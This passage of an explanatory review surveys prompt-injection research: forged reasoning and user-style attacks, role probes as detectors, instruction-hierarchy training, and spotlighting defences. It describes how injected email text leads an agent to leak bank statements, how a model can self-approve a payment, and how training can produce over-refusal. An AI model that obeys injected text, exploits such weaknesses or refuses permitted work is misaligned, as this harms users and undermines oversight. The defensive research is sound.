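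The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries with absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's clothes, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those with plausible reasons. Persuasion doesn't easily explain this, because a model evaluating the passage as a stranger's claim would presumably have treated clothing as irrelevant to whether it should describe drug synthesis.

The style did matter. When the researchers had a model rewrite each forgery in more normal language while keeping the argument, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They then made smaller edits, one kind at a time, and measured gpt-oss-20b's reasoning score for each.

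| Edit to the forged passage | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Changed pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| Replaced one typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replaced five such phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turned clipped syntax into ordinary prose | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

Across the benchmark, the unedited forgeries scored 79% as reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspect that the forgeries exaggerate the mannerisms of the reasoning style.

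They also pooled the 626 original and rewritten forgeries and sorted them by reasoning score. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Part of that increase comes from mixing two versions that differ greatly in both score and success. The smaller edits are better evidence, because the score and the success rate fall together over several steps.

These were models from late 2025. In their June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues say that closed frontier models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. In their view, the models seem to have learned to distrust passages that don't sound like their own thinking, rather than to perceive roles better. The models may therefore also come to doubt their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues consider that a safety problem in itself, because people read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted, and the reasoning is a poor guide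 if the model can disregard it.

### The user score and ordinary injections

User text has no uniform style to remove, so Ye and colleagues varied how far an injected command registered as the user's by changing the text around it. They wrote one command to send out a secrets file and placed it, with its wording fixed, in 212 different frames. Some frames stated in plain words who was speaking, some imitated the message headers of various chat templates, and others gave no hint of a role. They measured the user score only on the words of the command.

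Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. In 1,000 attempts against an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% for the commands with the lowest user scores to 70% for those with the highest.

The user score still predicted success in a regression that also included the role each frame declared. The researchers included the role because frames that mention a user might make better attacks for reasons unrelated to the score. The score's coefficient was 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so among frames declaring the same role, a user score 10 percentage points higher went with odds of success about 1.8 times as great.

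This experiment also bears on a disagreement about what "style" covers. Its frames included imitated headers and bare declarations, and Ye and colleagues explicitly extend their theory to such cues. Edelman and colleagues nevertheless attribute to Ye and colleagues the view that models infer roles from style alone, and they cite their own tests, in which imitation tags alone misled models. They are right that structure matters as well as style, and both groups think that cues an attacker can forge outweigh the real tag. The distinction between style and structure matters more for defence, because software that rewrote every tool result in neutral prose could still leave a model open to forged structure.

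### From correlation to cause

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the text, and both the score and the behaviour changed. This shows that the text affects both, but not that the behaviour changed because the represented role did. For example, clipped syntax might raise compliance by making a passage read as an order, regardless of who seems to be speaking. The absurd reasons and the regression make such explanations less likely, but the direct test would be to keep the text the same, push the activations towards or away from the user direction, and see whether the agent's actions change accordingly.

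Balp-Straffon and colleagues probed for a related quantity, which instruction a model would follow when the system and the user conflicted. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that followed the system instruction in only 10% of these conflicts. Just before the model began its reply, a probe could predict which one it would follow with a balanced accuracy of 97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and how each side had phrased its instruction reached 80%, and any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere.

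The researchers then intervened. During generation they added a fixed vector to the activations at layer 12,

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction that a probe had found and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Averaging the directions from four probes, one for each of four conflicts, raised compliance with the system instruction from 13.2% to 53.0% of coherent replies. Yet the direction that separated the two outcomes best raised it only to 15.6%. Three standard ways of fitting a probe to the same data also gave directions that were nearly at right angles to one another, although all three separated the outcomes well.

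The probe learned which instruction the model was about to follow, not who had written it. A model could encode that whether or not it had identified the speakers correctly, so the result is not good evidence that models encode some belief about the source of instructions, which is what Edelman and colleagues cite it for. More generally, a direction can predict something accurately even if the model makes little use of it, and that caution applies to the user score too. The steering evidence also covers only one small model and four harmless conflicts, such as whether to use bulleted or numbered lists.

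Ye and colleagues tested role probes on only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran all 1,000 agent attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the smallest OpenAI model they used. A linear probe also works only if a model represents roles along separable directions. Every model they tested cleanly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer did so for reasoning. The clearest demonstrations come from gpt-oss-20b, which separated reasoning unusually well and so suited the method.

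### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

The rival explanation is that a model knows the source and obeys anyway. The best evidence for it comes from Dong and colleagues' work on Qwen3-8B, as summarised by Gupta and Tembey (2026) in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. Dong and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether an agent had just read an injection. In 47.0% of the 634 turns where the probe correctly flagged one, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took a non-defensive action. Similarly, in one of the transcripts that Ye and colleagues published, the agent notes that it is not allowed to upload secrets, then goes along with the forged reasoning.

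However, a model can recognise that a request is dangerous and still think it came from the user. Going ahead is then a failure of caution. The 47.0% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of these turns in which the model knew the words were a stranger's and obeyed them, and the real share could be much lower.

Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security vendor Operant AI, also ran an outside test of role probes. They gave two newer open-weight models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, 2,000 injections each and compared them with 1,000 harmless inputs. If attacks work through role confusion, a role score should distinguish successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it distinguishes failed ones. It did so on both models, with an AUC of 0.82 for successful attacks against 0.63 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.80 against 0.76 on Gemma, though the gap on Gemma is small. The test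 also used the system score instead of the user score. It put the outside text in the user's message, so it resembles a user pasting in a document more than an agent opening an email.

A measure of how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's original instruction was better at identifying successful attacks, reaching 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. The role a model assigns to a line may therefore be only one factor in whether it follows that line. Misattribution seems to explain much of prompt injection, but models may also disobey the user even when they identify the speaker correctly. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in the same set of attacks.

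### Probes as detectors

The software that assembles the input always has access to each message's true role. If a probe shows that the model represents part of a tool result as something else, the software can flag the mismatch before the model acts. Ye and colleagues raised this possibility and left it open. Edelman and colleagues built such a detector for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

They first changed the training data, generating whole conversations with realistic tags and turn orders instead of single passages. They filled the messages with random tokens so the text had no style or meaning. The probe learned to separate tool text from user and assistant text, using activations from every layer. The detector scores a tool result by its highest-scoring token, which prevents an attacker from hiding an injection by padding it with innocent text.

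On both models, the detector caught more than 99% of the attacks with no false positives, although its training data contained no injections. It outperformed both the probes that Edelman and colleagues had trained on real injections and the best of more than 100 probes modeled on the method of Ye and colleagues. The detector still flagged all 1,000 test cases on each model when the injection included the line that had spoiled the models' own answers about sources.

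The probe raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 700. That rate could still be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day. The test counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries, a reasonable choice for a detector of successful spoofing. These attacks were new to the probe, but no attacker had kept revising them to evade it.

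The detector is designed to find only text that impersonates another role. It has no mismatch to flag when a model correctly represents a line as part of an email and obeys it anyway, or when an Acme invoice contains a false account number. The method also requires access to the activations, so the company that runs the model has to install it. Anthropic appears to do something similar. Edelman and colleagues report that its system card for Claude Opus 5 discusses linear probes that detect and flag injected instructions.

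### When a model takes its own words for the user's

Role confusion can occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command, then in later turns treats it as if the user had said it. They link to several reports of this but give no rate, and outsiders can't run a role probe on Claude because its activations aren't public. The pattern is consistent with the theory, under which the assistant's tag should be no better than the tool tag at overriding a user's style.

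A person also grants an agent permission through the user role. Suppose the Acme agent stops to ask whether it should pay an unusually large invoice, then, in the same output, writes a line in the user's style approving the payment. If it later reads that line as the user's answer, it has approved the payment without any person's consent.

The detector that Edelman and colleagues built would miss this, because it was trained with user and assistant text in the same class. A probe that separated those two roles might catch it. The software can check approvals more simply, because it has a record of whether the user sent a message.

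## Training models to rank speakers, and why the training generalises poorly

Training tries to improve the model's judgement, whereas a detector leaves it unchanged and flags its failures. Developers show the model conflicts between speakers of different rank and reward it for following the right one.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the ranking that OpenAI has since built on. They argued that models of the time gave a stranger's web page the same priority as the operator's system message, like a computer that runs every program with full administrative rights. They therefore trained a model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then tool outputs.

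### Aligned and misaligned instructions

A model that ignored everyone below the top rank would be useless to its users. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the goals and rules set by higher-ranked speakers, as when a customer asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. An instruction is misaligned if it opposes those goals or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions, ignore misaligned ones where it can, and refuse only if it cannot proceed otherwise.

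For aligned instructions, the researchers split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they usually trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. In the Acme case, a trainer would record how the agent pays the invoice when the email lacks the extra line, then put the line back and train the agent to pay it the same way.

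The researchers generated injections for web browsing by training a second model to write them into search results and rewarding it for confusing the first. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. They left three things out of the training data to test whether the training would generalise: injections through tools other than browsing, attempts to extract passwords or other private information from the system message, and jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden answers.

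The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a version not trained on the conflicts. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. Describing the ranking in the system message helped far less than training. But the trained model complied less often than before with two sets of harmless requests designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this, but thought the model was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

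All of this training teaches the model how to respond to an instruction given its rank. Wallace and colleagues relied on the special tokens to mark each message's rank.

### Conflicts that a program can mark

In March 2026, OpenAI published a much larger effort, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). It aimed to train models on conflicts through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a score determines which ones it learns to repeat. The paper identifies three obstacles. A model may fail because the task is hard, even though it ranked the speakers correctly. If another model does the scoring, the trained model may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. And a model can do well on many conflicts by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

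Their rule for resolving conflicts starts with $B_0$, the set of all possible replies, and works down from system to developer to user to tool. If $C_i$ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A role's instructions count only if at least one reply can follow them and still satisfy every higher role. This rule doesn't block an injection that contradicts no higher instruction. In the Acme email, the agent can pay the invoice and also forward the bank statements, so the rule, applied literally, wrongly accepts the sender's demand unless someone of higher rank has forbidden forwarding them. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned, and OpenAI's Model Spec avoids it by giving tool text no authority.

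The conflicts in IH-Challenge are all simple contradictions. A high-ranked message sets a rule, such as "include a certain word", "reply only in valid JSON" or "never reveal this PIN". An attacker then uses a lower-ranked message to try to get the model to break it. A short Python program checks the reply against the rule, and nothing the attacker writes can change what counts as correct.

The dataset leaves the lower-ranked message blank. During training, an attacking model with no safety training fills it in by proposing a message, testing it on the current version of the model being trained, and revising it after seeing the score. The attacker doesn't learn between rounds, but its attacks get harder because the model it attacks improves. To discourage blanket refusal, some tasks contain harmless requests that the attacker has reworded to look forbidden, and count refusal as a failure.

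Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks. Its average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows some of the individual scores, as well as scores for over-refusal and general usefulness. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
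| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Permitted requests, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Permitted requests, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Share of chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The perfect score on prompt injection is striking because the training tasks are so unlike an agent reading email. But that score comes from a fixed set of attacks, and human attackers who could keep revising their attempts still beat the trained model on 11.7% of tasks. Scores on science and mathematics hardly changed, but users would probably notice the drop in the last two rows.

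Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the tasks that penalise refusal. Its average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but its score on permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can therefore score higher on robustness by refusing too much.

### One field for instructions, another for data

Sizhe Chen led two academic projects that replace the ranking with a single distinction between instructions and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) requires an application to submit its instruction and its data in separate fields, much as in a parameterised query. The model should follow only the instructions in the instruction field.

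StruQ uses ordinary code to mark the two fields with reserved tokens and delete any imitations of those tokens from the data. The code repeats the deletion until nothing changes, so that removing one marker can't create another. The model must still learn what the fields mean through training.

The training set starts from ordinary pairs of tasks and answers. Half the examples remain as they are. In a quarter, the researchers add an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they put a fake answer to the original task and imitation field markers before the added instruction, as if the model had finished and received a new request. Examples with no data field also stay unchanged. The correct output is always the answer to the original instruction.

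On two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, handwritten attacks then succeeded at most 2% of the time. The success rate of attacks with slightly altered field markers, which the filter would miss, fell from 96% to 1%. Answer quality barely changed. On a standard comparison of answers, Llama's score went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%. Attacks that a program had optimised against the model were harder to stop. The success rate of one such method fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral, but the strongest method, which needs access to the model's internals, still succeeded more than half the time on both.

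Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced that weakness to the training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer, but a language model can produce an enormous number of other answers, and making one likelier does little to make a particular wrong one less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, using a method called direct preference optimisation:

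$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input with an injection in its data field, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made $y$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the frozen copy does, and the comparison with that copy keeps the model from drifting too far from it.

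In the Acme case, $x$ holds the user's request in the instruction field and the whole email in the data field. The preferred answer pays the invoice, using the account number from the email, and does nothing about the bank statements. The rejected answer forwards the statements. SecAlign's recipe doesn't require a person to write either answer. It takes an injected instruction from another training example and uses that example's correct answer as the rejected answer.

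However, the recipe omits replies that follow both the user's instruction and the injection. Its rejected answer, $y_l$, follows only the injection, so it would forward the statements without paying the invoice. A thief would prefer an agent that does both, because the user would see the invoice paid and suspect nothing. A developer training an agent would therefore have to add such replies to the rejected answers.

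On five open models, SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0%. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, optimised attacks succeeded 8% of the time against SecAlign and 45% against StruQ, and SecAlign did not measurably reduce quality. The main tests were very different from attacks on an agent that handles mail and money. Each injection was an instruction to print one harmless word, and Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply began with that word.

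In both projects' training data, the genuine instruction comes before the injected one. A model could therefore fit the data equally well by following only the first instruction or by learning what the fields mean.

### Recognising the speaker or recognising the attack

In nearly all tests, the attacks always come from the lower-ranked speaker, so a model that distinguishes roles behaves identically to one that has memorised attacks.

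Wang and colleagues separated the two by changing where the attack appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built along the lines Wallace and colleagues had described. They then wrote 50 scenarios in which the system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user made one. In one version, the user also told the model to drop its restrictions. In the other, the same sentence appeared at the end of the system message, where it had the operator's authority.

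Before the fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% of the time when it came from the operator. Afterwards, it refused 99.8% of the time for the user and 99.2% for the operator. The fine-tuned model was almost perfectly secure by the usual measure, but it had become less sensitive to who was speaking.

The experiment is small, and the fine-tuned model was Wang and colleagues' own reconstruction, not OpenAI's. A system message that sets a restriction and then lifts it is also unusual, so a cautious model might reasonably refuse. But these objections don't explain why the difference between the two versions almost disappeared after the training.

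IH-Challenge doesn't remove this ambiguity. Guo and colleagues put adversarial instructions only in lower-ranked messages, because otherwise the Python program couldn't determine in advance which reply was correct. The tasks with permitted requests help to some extent, since the model has to read the higher-ranked rule to find out whether it may reveal a password, but it doesn't have to work out who asked. The trained model also did better against held-out attacks that included a fake system message. This is more encouraging, though a model could learn to distrust fake system messages without learning to find the real one.

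### Shortcuts that survive a good score

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the training data contained no attacks to memorise. The model still learned to rely on the type of task and then on position, but its scores barely showed this. The first round of training raised its resistance to one set of password-extraction attacks from 10% to 90%, even though the trained model's replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user text.

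Attacks from TensorTrust, an online game in which players attack each other's prompts, exposed the problem better. On two sets of these attacks, the same model resisted only 33%. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to 96% and 72%, but the resulting model broke down when a few generic sentences came before its main instruction. Training on examples with such sentences helped, but Wang and colleagues expect to need such repairs indefinitely because each round of training data will leave some other shortcut open.

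The genuine signals of who is speaking may be too weak. Only the order of the messages and the tokens between them reliably separate the system's text from the user's. Models see few such tokens in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn from ordinary text, but they develop strong mechanisms for marking the first few tokens of any input. Giving the role markers extra training barely helped. Resistance rose from 33% to 35% on one TensorTrust set and fell from 33% to 32% on the other.

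Edelman and colleagues tracked a shortcut through training in a model small enough to inspect. They invented a language in which users and tools draw words at random from different distributions, so their styles differ only in which words are common. The assistant's reply follows one distribution after a user message and another after a tool message. To predict the reply, a two-layer transformer has to identify whether the last message came from a user or a tool.

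The researchers trained it in three stages modelled on those of a real system. In the first, 90% of the conversations had no markers, and the rest had typed markers and role names, like transcripts on the web. In the second, every message had real special tokens. The third was security training, in which half the documents contained some tool messages with user-style words or user messages with tool-style words, and the model learned to reply according to the true role.

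After the second stage, the model handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and ignored typed imitations of the markers, but misleading words fooled it. After the third stage, it resisted misleading words but fell for the imitations. An attack that combined the two worked nearly as well after the security training as before it.

The attention patterns, averaged over 64 training runs, fit this account. Before the security training, the model attended mainly to the words of the latest message. Afterwards, it attended to the most recent role name that followed anything resembling the start of a message. The training had taught it not to rely on words, and structure was the nearest alternative. Typed markers had been accurate in the first stage, and no imitation markers appeared in the second or third, so the model was never penalised for relying on them.

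Edelman and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, the model that had failed both halves of their "Who Said What" test. They fine-tuned one copy on misleading content and another on imitation tags, then tested each on imitations and contexts it had not seen in training. The figures show how often each version named the correct sender.

| Test | Original | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation tags |
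|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own tags | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation tags | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The training generalised perfectly within each kind of attack. The copy trained on four styles of imitation tag rejected seven new ones, including Qwen's own. But almost nothing carried over from one kind of attack to the other. Even 36.2% accuracy is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

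This may explain how commercial models can resist most published injections and still obey a forged user message. If developers train mainly against suspicious wording, their models may have come to rely more on structure. This is still a hypothesis, because outsiders don't know what the companies train on. The Qwen experiment also measured answers about who sent a message, not actions, and it trained each copy on only one kind of attack. A copy trained on both might well have passed every test in the table. StruQ's results suggest this, since a quarter of its training examples contained imitation markers, and attacks using near-copies of the real markers then almost always failed.

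Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist their attacks entirely once developers add those attacks to the training data. But they argue that this wouldn't show that a model had learned the correct rule, and that the model might still fail on an imitation nobody had thought to include.

### More speakers, more ranks

Both academic recipes distinguish two kinds of text, and OpenAI's distinguish three or four. An agent may deal with more sources, including notes from earlier sessions, configuration files and other agents. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets up a hierarchy of five levels. It found no published recipe with more than three or four, and none that tested every pair of levels against each other.

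The paper borrows from military-style computer security, in which a user with low clearance may not write to a document of higher classification. Likewise, a tool output may not override a platform's safety rule. The training method extends a SecAlign-style preference objective to account for the severity of a violation, because overriding a safety rule does more damage than a mix-up between two low-ranked sources.

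There is good reason to test every pair of speakers. In the IH-Challenge results, scores improved by 11 points on conflicts between system and user and by 12 on those between developer and user, but didn't improve on conflicts between system and developer. A model that had learned a general rule about rank should have improved on all three.

Finer rankings also make attribution harder, because the model has more boundaries to get right than the single one between two fields. With five levels, it has to distinguish a saved note from a user's message and a user's message from an operator's. If it mistakes text from one level for text from the level above, that text gains the higher level's authority.

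### What training is worth

Training is still worthwhile. The strongest handwritten attacks succeeded against an undefended Llama-7B 96% of the time, and most attackers will try something simple before they spend hours optimising. Training is also the obvious remedy when a model correctly identifies the source of an instruction but obeys it anyway, a failure that better labels can't fix.

Almost all the extra computation happens during training. SecAlign adjusts less than 0.5% of the model's weights and needs four data-centre processors, and the trained model answers as quickly as before. Defences that use a second model to check or rewrite every reply add computation each time.

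Applications need little or no change to benefit from this training. If a product already puts its text in the correct roles, its operator only has to switch to the better-trained model. StruQ and SecAlign require slightly more, since the application has to keep its instruction and its data separate. OpenAI reportedly used the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, a widely available model from 2024. In Chen and colleagues' SecAlign tests, one common handwritten attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini only 1% of the time.

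A well-trained model may also need fewer additions to its prompt. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. Most such additions made the trained version only a little more robust and reduced its ability more than the original's, and some made it less robust.

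## Marking untrusted text inside the prompt

An operator who builds on somebody else's model usually can't retrain it, but does control the text that goes into it. The operator can also tell where each piece of text came from, because its own software fetched the Acme email. The software can alter the email before the model reads it, so that all of it looks different from the user's request, and add a line to the system message explaining what the difference means.

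In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested three ways to mark untrusted text in a prompt. StruQ also marks off outside text, using reserved delimiters, but a model has to be trained to understand them. With spotlighting, the operator explains the marks in words, and so can try it on any model that follows instructions.

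### Delimiting, data marking and encoding

Here is one sentence of the Acme email under each form.

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | `The invoice is due on 30 June.` |
| Delimiting | `<<The invoice is due on 30 June.>>` |
| Data marking | `The^invoice^is^due^on^30^June.` |
| Encoding (base64) | `VGhlIGludm9pY2UgaXMgZHVlIG9uIDMwIEp1bmUu` |

Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text, and the system message tells the model never to obey anything between them. In a long email, a line in the middle may be thousands of tokens from either symbol. Data marking replaces every space with a symbol, so every word has a mark next to it. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code, which the model must decode as it works.

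Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They tested these on three OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. Warning the model about injections barely helped, and adding delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Data marking cut the rate to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%. When the task was answering questions about a document, the rates on GPT-3.5-Turbo were 8.0% with data marking and 1.8% with encoding. The rate on GPT-4 with data marking was 1.0%.

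Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. If an agent paid the invoice and also forwarded the bank statements, the attack would have counted as a failure, although they say a looser measure showed the same trends.

Data marking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding did little harm to GPT-4 on most of them, but it badly damaged GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made decoding mistakes. That casts some doubt on the lowest attack success rates, which come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, because a model that misreads the document also misreads the injection in it. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models and data marking for the rest. They advise against delimiting in practice, because a sender who learns the symbols can type them.

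### Making the mark hard to forge

Hines and colleagues assume that an attacker has read the system message, including its description of the mark, so they choose a new mark before every call to the model. If the mark is a string of $k$ symbols from a set of $N$, the chance of guessing it is $1/N^k$. With five symbols from a set of 20, that is one in 3.2 million.

If the marks only replace spaces, a sender can avoid them by writing without spaces, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting them at random points between tokens. Some codes are also unsafe. Applying a simple letter-substitution cipher twice can restore the original text, so a sender could scramble an instruction in advance and the operator's own software would unscramble it. Base64 avoids this because it doesn't turn ordinary text into readable sentences.

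These precautions deal with forgery. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building injection tests from ordinary agent benchmarks, wraps each tool result in a random string created for that run, so nobody could have included it in an email written earlier. But an attacker doesn't need to forge the mark if the model follows instructions in text that is marked as untrusted.

### Why marking might work

Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They compare it with old telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as the conversation but at different frequencies. This kept voices from interfering with the controls by accident, but people could still imitate the control tones to make free calls, and telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues suggest that marking may similarly move outside text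 into a different region of the model's internal representations. If so, a role probe should give the extra line in the Acme email a lower user score after the software marks it.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind inserted a special control token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. After varying the settings, they concluded that the method works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text. The model can still summarise the fragments but is less likely to act on them. They therefore expect the method to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word. If they are right about the mechanism, the model may not have become any better at recognising the source of the text.

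The table shows how often three automated attack methods got Gemini models to leak a passport number, before and after spotlighting. The marks were not in place when the methods searched for effective wording.

| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 97.6% → 3.0% | 98.2% → 33.4% | 96.8% → 18.0% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% → 0% | 99.4% → 3.4% | 98.6% → 13.0% |
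| TAP | 82.4% → 0% | 87.8% → 8.6% | 100% → 75.2% |

Beam Search adds strings of odd tokens, which broken tokenisation would probably disrupt, while the other two methods write ordinary language. The 2.0 tests used calendar entries instead of email, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. On 1.5 Flash, the low rates came with many empty replies, 67.8% under Actor Critic and 44.4% under TAP, so the model often avoided the leak by producing nothing. Summaries of harmless emails were about as good as before. The marks roughly doubled the number of tokens in the untrusted text, usually adding 100 to 200.

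Attackers who adapt to the marks do better than this, and participants in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting.

### Results on newer models

Most of the recent tests use the version built into AgentDojo. *RAISED* (2026) says it wraps each tool result in a fixed pair of angled quotation marks, the form Hines and colleagues advised against. The attack success rates below come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) for GPT-4o and from *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) for the other models. The last column shows a rival method in which the software repeats the user's request after each tool result.

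| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Repeating the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models tend to follow later lines over an operator's policy at the start of the prompt. The weak result on Qwen3 fits this finding, because the rule about marked text is also at the start, whereas repeating the user's request puts that request last. But gpt-oss usually followed the operator's policy in the same study, and marking helped it even less, so position can't be the whole explanation.

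Marking did little harm to performance when there was no attack. The share of tasks completed rose from 61.9% to 70.1% on gpt-oss-120b, barely changed on Llama and fell from 83.5% to 80.4% on Qwen3.

*AgentShield* (2026) found that the effect of spotlighting varied between models, and in one case it raised the attack success rate. GPT-5-mini resisted every attack in that test with or without spotlighting, so its result could not improve. Fixed attacks are becoming too weak to show whether marking helps the newest models.

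### A mark informs the model but does not bind it

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a general limit on marking. Let $f(x)$ be a model's response to an unmarked email $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the marked version. Suppose that different emails always have different marked versions, so that marking loses no information. Then there is another possible model, $g$, that undoes the marking before it responds:

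$$g(y) = f(m^{-1}(y)), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g(m(x)) = f(x)$$

If $f$ forwards the bank statements after reading the raw email, $g$ forwards them after reading the marked one. This holds for every such marking, however elaborate or secret. An agent whose model never obeys marked text is secure in the paper's sense, but it runs the same software as the agent that uses $g$ and differs only in the model. The proof therefore shows that the security comes from an assumption about the model, which the marking can't enforce. Because the proof concerns the worst possible model, it doesn't predict how often a real one will ignore the marks.

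Like any clearer label, a mark helps mainly when the model would otherwise misread the source of the text, and less when the model recognises the source but complies anyway. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) uses data marking as a baseline and classes it as a prompt-level defence. Some of the other defences it tests check the agent's actions or the flow of information.

Marks also treat every line of the email alike. *PARSE* (2026) objects that they give no signal when injected text resembles the rest of the document. They do still show that the text came from outside, but they mark the real due date and a false account number the same way. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests putting random delimiters between the individual fields of a tool result, to stop a sender from forging the boundaries between fields. That doesn't help if the thief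 controls Acme's mailbox and writes a false number in the right place.

### Checking which instruction an answer serves

Two methods also run ordinary code on the model's reply. The model may still answer an injected instruction, but the code discards that answer.

In *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), software uses a keyed hash function to generate five unpredictable tags for each query. Two tags enclose the user's instruction and the outside text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its answer to anything else. The prompt explains the scheme and includes worked examples. Code then extracts only the text tagged as the answer to the user.

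FATH was tested on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 with injections that asked for a web address, the answer to a question or the classification of a text. Without a defence, standard handwritten attacks succeeded between 30% and 98% of the time. With FATH, they succeeded at most 10% of the time on Llama and 2% on GPT-3.5. However, the answers got worse when GPT-3.5 judged them on a ten-point scale, with Llama's average falling from 8.31 to 6.73 and GPT-3.5's from 7.94 to 6.91. The researchers suspect the scores fell because the code removes the reasoning.

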